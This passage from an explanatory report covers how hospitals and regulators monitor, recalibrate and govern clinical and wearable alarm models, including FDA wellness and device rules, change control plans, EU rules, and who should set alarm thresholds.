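The table lists what to track, with suggested limits in the last column. A hospital or company should set its own limits before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result.

| Measure | How to collect it | When to review the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm burden | Weekly alarms in total and per 100 patient-days | Either is 50% above normal for a week |
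| Share confirmed | Clinicians' judgements in hospital, cuff or ECG results at home | A steady fall over several hundred alarms |
| Share ignored or switched off | Alarms without a response by the deadline, wearers who disable notifications | A rise of ten percentage points |
| Missed events | A monthly audit of patients who had the event and no alarm | Several misses with the same cause |
| Calibration | Stated and actual risk, mainly in people below the threshold | Actual risk is double the stated risk, or half of it |
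| Results by group | All of the above by age, sex, ethnicity, ward, device model and software version | One group gets worse while the total looks steady |

Alarms are worth counting both in total and per patient-day. In the data from the 24 hospitals, the total number of alarms two weeks after the first COVID-19 case was only 13% above its earlier average because the hospitals were emptying, but alarms per 100 patient-days were already up by 68%. A hospital that tracked only the total would have waited another week for a clear signal.

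Changes in the share of alarms that are confirmed take longer to detect. In the Tufts hospitals where Tuttle and colleagues tested the revised Epic model, there were six false alarms for each true one. At that rate, the number of patients with sepsis among 100 with an alarm could vary by chance between about 8 and 21, so finding only nine in a month doesn't show that the model has become less accurate. CUSUM suits this measure because it adds up small shortfalls over time.

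Calibration is easiest to check among people below the alarm threshold, since no alarm has changed their treatment. Results by group matter because totals can hide a large change in one group. If false alarms triple in a group that accounts for a tenth of them, the total rises by only 20%.

A result outside its limit should start a review, not an automatic change to the model. Reviewers should check the data first, because a sudden jump is more likely to come from a broken feed or a new sensor than from a change in patients. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) assigns this work to a quality assurance team, which investigates the cause and then chooses the remedy.

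If the model still ranks people well but its stated risks are too high or too low, it needs recalibration, which means correcting the link between score and risk and then resetting the threshold. If the ranking has got worse, the model needs retraining and a new silent trial. The hospital should switch the alarms off at once if the scores rest on faulty data, if net benefit falls below zero, or if staff can no longer answer the alarms and nobody can safely raise the threshold that day. It needs a fallback ready, such as regular observations with an ordinary early warning score, so that patients are still monitored when the alarms are off.

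### Wellness product or medical device

In the United States, the rules for a monitor depend mostly on its maker's stated purpose for it and the information it gives the wearer. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on January 6, covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. The agency does not intend to check whether these products meet its device rules, which include review before sale, quality systems and reports of adverse events.

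The guidance allows a wellness product to estimate blood pressure or blood oxygen with a light sensor. If the values look like those doctors use, the maker has to validate them, but its own tests may be enough. The product may also suggest seeing a health professional when a reading falls outside the range for wellness use, but the message cannot name a disease, call the reading abnormal or include a clinical threshold. The product cannot give ongoing alerts to manage a disease. It also doesn't qualify as a wellness product if it claims "medical grade" accuracy.

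These limits make a wellness band's alarms less useful than a medical device's. A message that gives the chance of atrial fibrillation and explains what to do next would make the band a medical device, so a wellness band can only hint that something may be worth checking. Its maker also doesn't have to publish how often the hint is right.

WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, offered a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. In July 2025, the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) called the feature an unauthorised medical device because a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low pressure. The agency said disclaimers did not change this, and it cited evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It also warned that a falsely low reading could reassure somebody who needed treatment.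 WHOOP refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

The January 2026 guidance then listed a wrist-worn product that estimates blood pressure with a light sensor as an example of a low-risk wellness product, provided its values are validated. In June 2026, the FDA told WHOOP in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device rules for the feature, citing the new guidance and changes WHOOP had made to the product and its labelling. The letter does not list those changes.

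An FDA official told companies in a webinar that the policy's basic tenets "remain unchanged". In practice, though, the policy on blood pressure has nearly reversed, since the warning letter had said that estimating it "is not a low-risk function". WHOOP says it trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions and checked the results against clinical readings, according to SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. Validation reduces the danger of falsely low readings, but a disclaimer will not stop people with hypertension from relying on the readings they get.

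### What the FDA requires of a device

Apple's hypertension feature is a medical device because it screens for a named condition. It belongs to a category of heart software that suggests a condition for follow-up without diagnosing it. According to *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026), a final order in September 2026 confirmed this category as Class II, the middle tier of risk, with special controls. The order builds on a 2023 decision about Viz HCM.

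The FDA reviewed how Apple's feature performed but did not choose its threshold. After launch, the company must report adverse events and keep records of design changes. These duties are a poor way to catch missed warnings, because a person with undiagnosed hypertension who gets no alert has no event to report.

Hospital software can also be a medical device. Under *21 CFR 870.2210* (reproduced by Innolitics), software that predicts heart and circulation problems from vital signs is available only on prescription and must not direct treatment by itself. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the harder it is for clinicians to see how the software advising them works, the more likely the FDA is to treat it as a device.

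Models that hospitals build for themselves fit badly into this system. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA head Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for models made and used in academic medical centres. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

### Changes approved in advance

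A company can ask the FDA to approve future changes along with the device, in a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their risks. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) gives the example of an intensive-care alarm whose maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another application. If the new version can also predict a crisis before it starts, the maker needs a new application to advertise this.

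Comparing each update with the original device is important. Suppose sensitivity starts at 80%, the margin is three points, and each update lowers sensitivity by two. If the maker compared each update only with the previous version, all of them would pass, and sensitivity would fall to 70% after five. If the maker compared them with the original, the second update would fail because sensitivity would be four points lower.

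Apple's plan, which covers retraining and changes to the notification rules, also uses the first release as the standard. When the watch hardware changes, participants wear a watch on each wrist for 30 days and swap them halfway through, so that a difference between wrists isn't mistaken for a difference between sensors. The FDA summary does not include the margins. If the tests cover both sensitivity and specificity, Apple would have difficulty using the plan to lower the threshold without changing the score, because specificity would fall.

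The guidance also suggests questions for a maker to answer about what happens after an update, including how it will notice worse results in some groups of patients, how it will track wrong diagnoses that don't count as adverse events, and whether it can return devices to the previous version. These are recommendations for makers that want such a plan. The FDA's broader advice on managing AI devices after launch has been a draft since January 2025, and the agency aims to finish it in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

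### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation forbids misleading claims about a device and requires its maker to keep collecting data on safety and performance after sale. The EU's AI Act, as published in 2024, also requires makers of high-risk systems to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, allow for human oversight and monitor the system in use. Neither law sets a required sensitivity or alarm threshold.

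Most of the AI Act's duties for medical monitors are not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The new deadline for high-risk systems is December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly bought time.

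| Rules | Threshold | Accuracy claims | Monitoring after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wellness product | Maker chooses, but may not show a clinical threshold | Clinical-looking values need validation, and "medical grade" is not allowed | FDA does not intend to enforce its reporting rules |
| US medical device | Maker proposes, FDA reviews the results | Must be truthful and fit the cleared use | Adverse event reports, plus any device-specific conditions |
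| EU medical device | Maker chooses and justifies | Must not mislead; the AI Act adds stated accuracy | Maker collects performance data; the AI Act adds duties from 2028 |

### Who should set the threshold

Under all of these rules, the maker normally chooses first. Whether it should also make the final decision depends on what each party knows and what each stands to gain or lose.

| Who | What they know best | What could bias them |
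|---|---|---|
| Maker | Scores from every user, and how accuracy changes with the threshold | Customers notice false alarms but rarely learn of missed warnings |
| Regulator | Results from competing products, including unpublished ones | Slow to act, and likelier to face blame for a visible failure |
| Hospital | Its own patients, outcomes and staffing | May raise the threshold to save money |
| Wearer | Their own fears, health and tolerance for worry | Doesn't bear the full cost of extra appointments |

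The maker of a consumer watch has a reason to set the alarm threshold too high, because false alarms annoy customers and a missed warning usually goes unnoticed. A company that sells sepsis software may set it too low, because a hospital will remember the patient who died without an alarm, and nurses, not the company, do the extra work that a low threshold creates.

Hospitals have the strongest claim to adjust a ward monitor, because no maker or regulator could have guessed how much the right threshold for the revised Epic model would differ between health systems. But a small hospital sees too few cases to test a threshold on its own. Under European law, organisations that substantially modify a high-risk AI system also take on the maker's duties, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. A maker can reduce the risk that changing a threshold has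 this effect by testing a range of thresholds and stating in the instructions that hospitals may choose within it.

For hospital monitors, the most sensible arrangement is for the maker to publish accuracy figures across the range of settings, the regulator to check them and require them again after launch, and a committee of doctors, nurses and patients to pick the setting. Watches have no such committee, so the regulator needs to do more. It could require makers to publish each year how many people received an alarm, how many people in a sample had the condition, and how many turned the feature off. Wearers could then choose among settings the maker has tested.

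Switching off a failing monitor can't wait for a committee, so each hospital should name somebody on every shift who may do it, and somebody else who must approve turning it back on.
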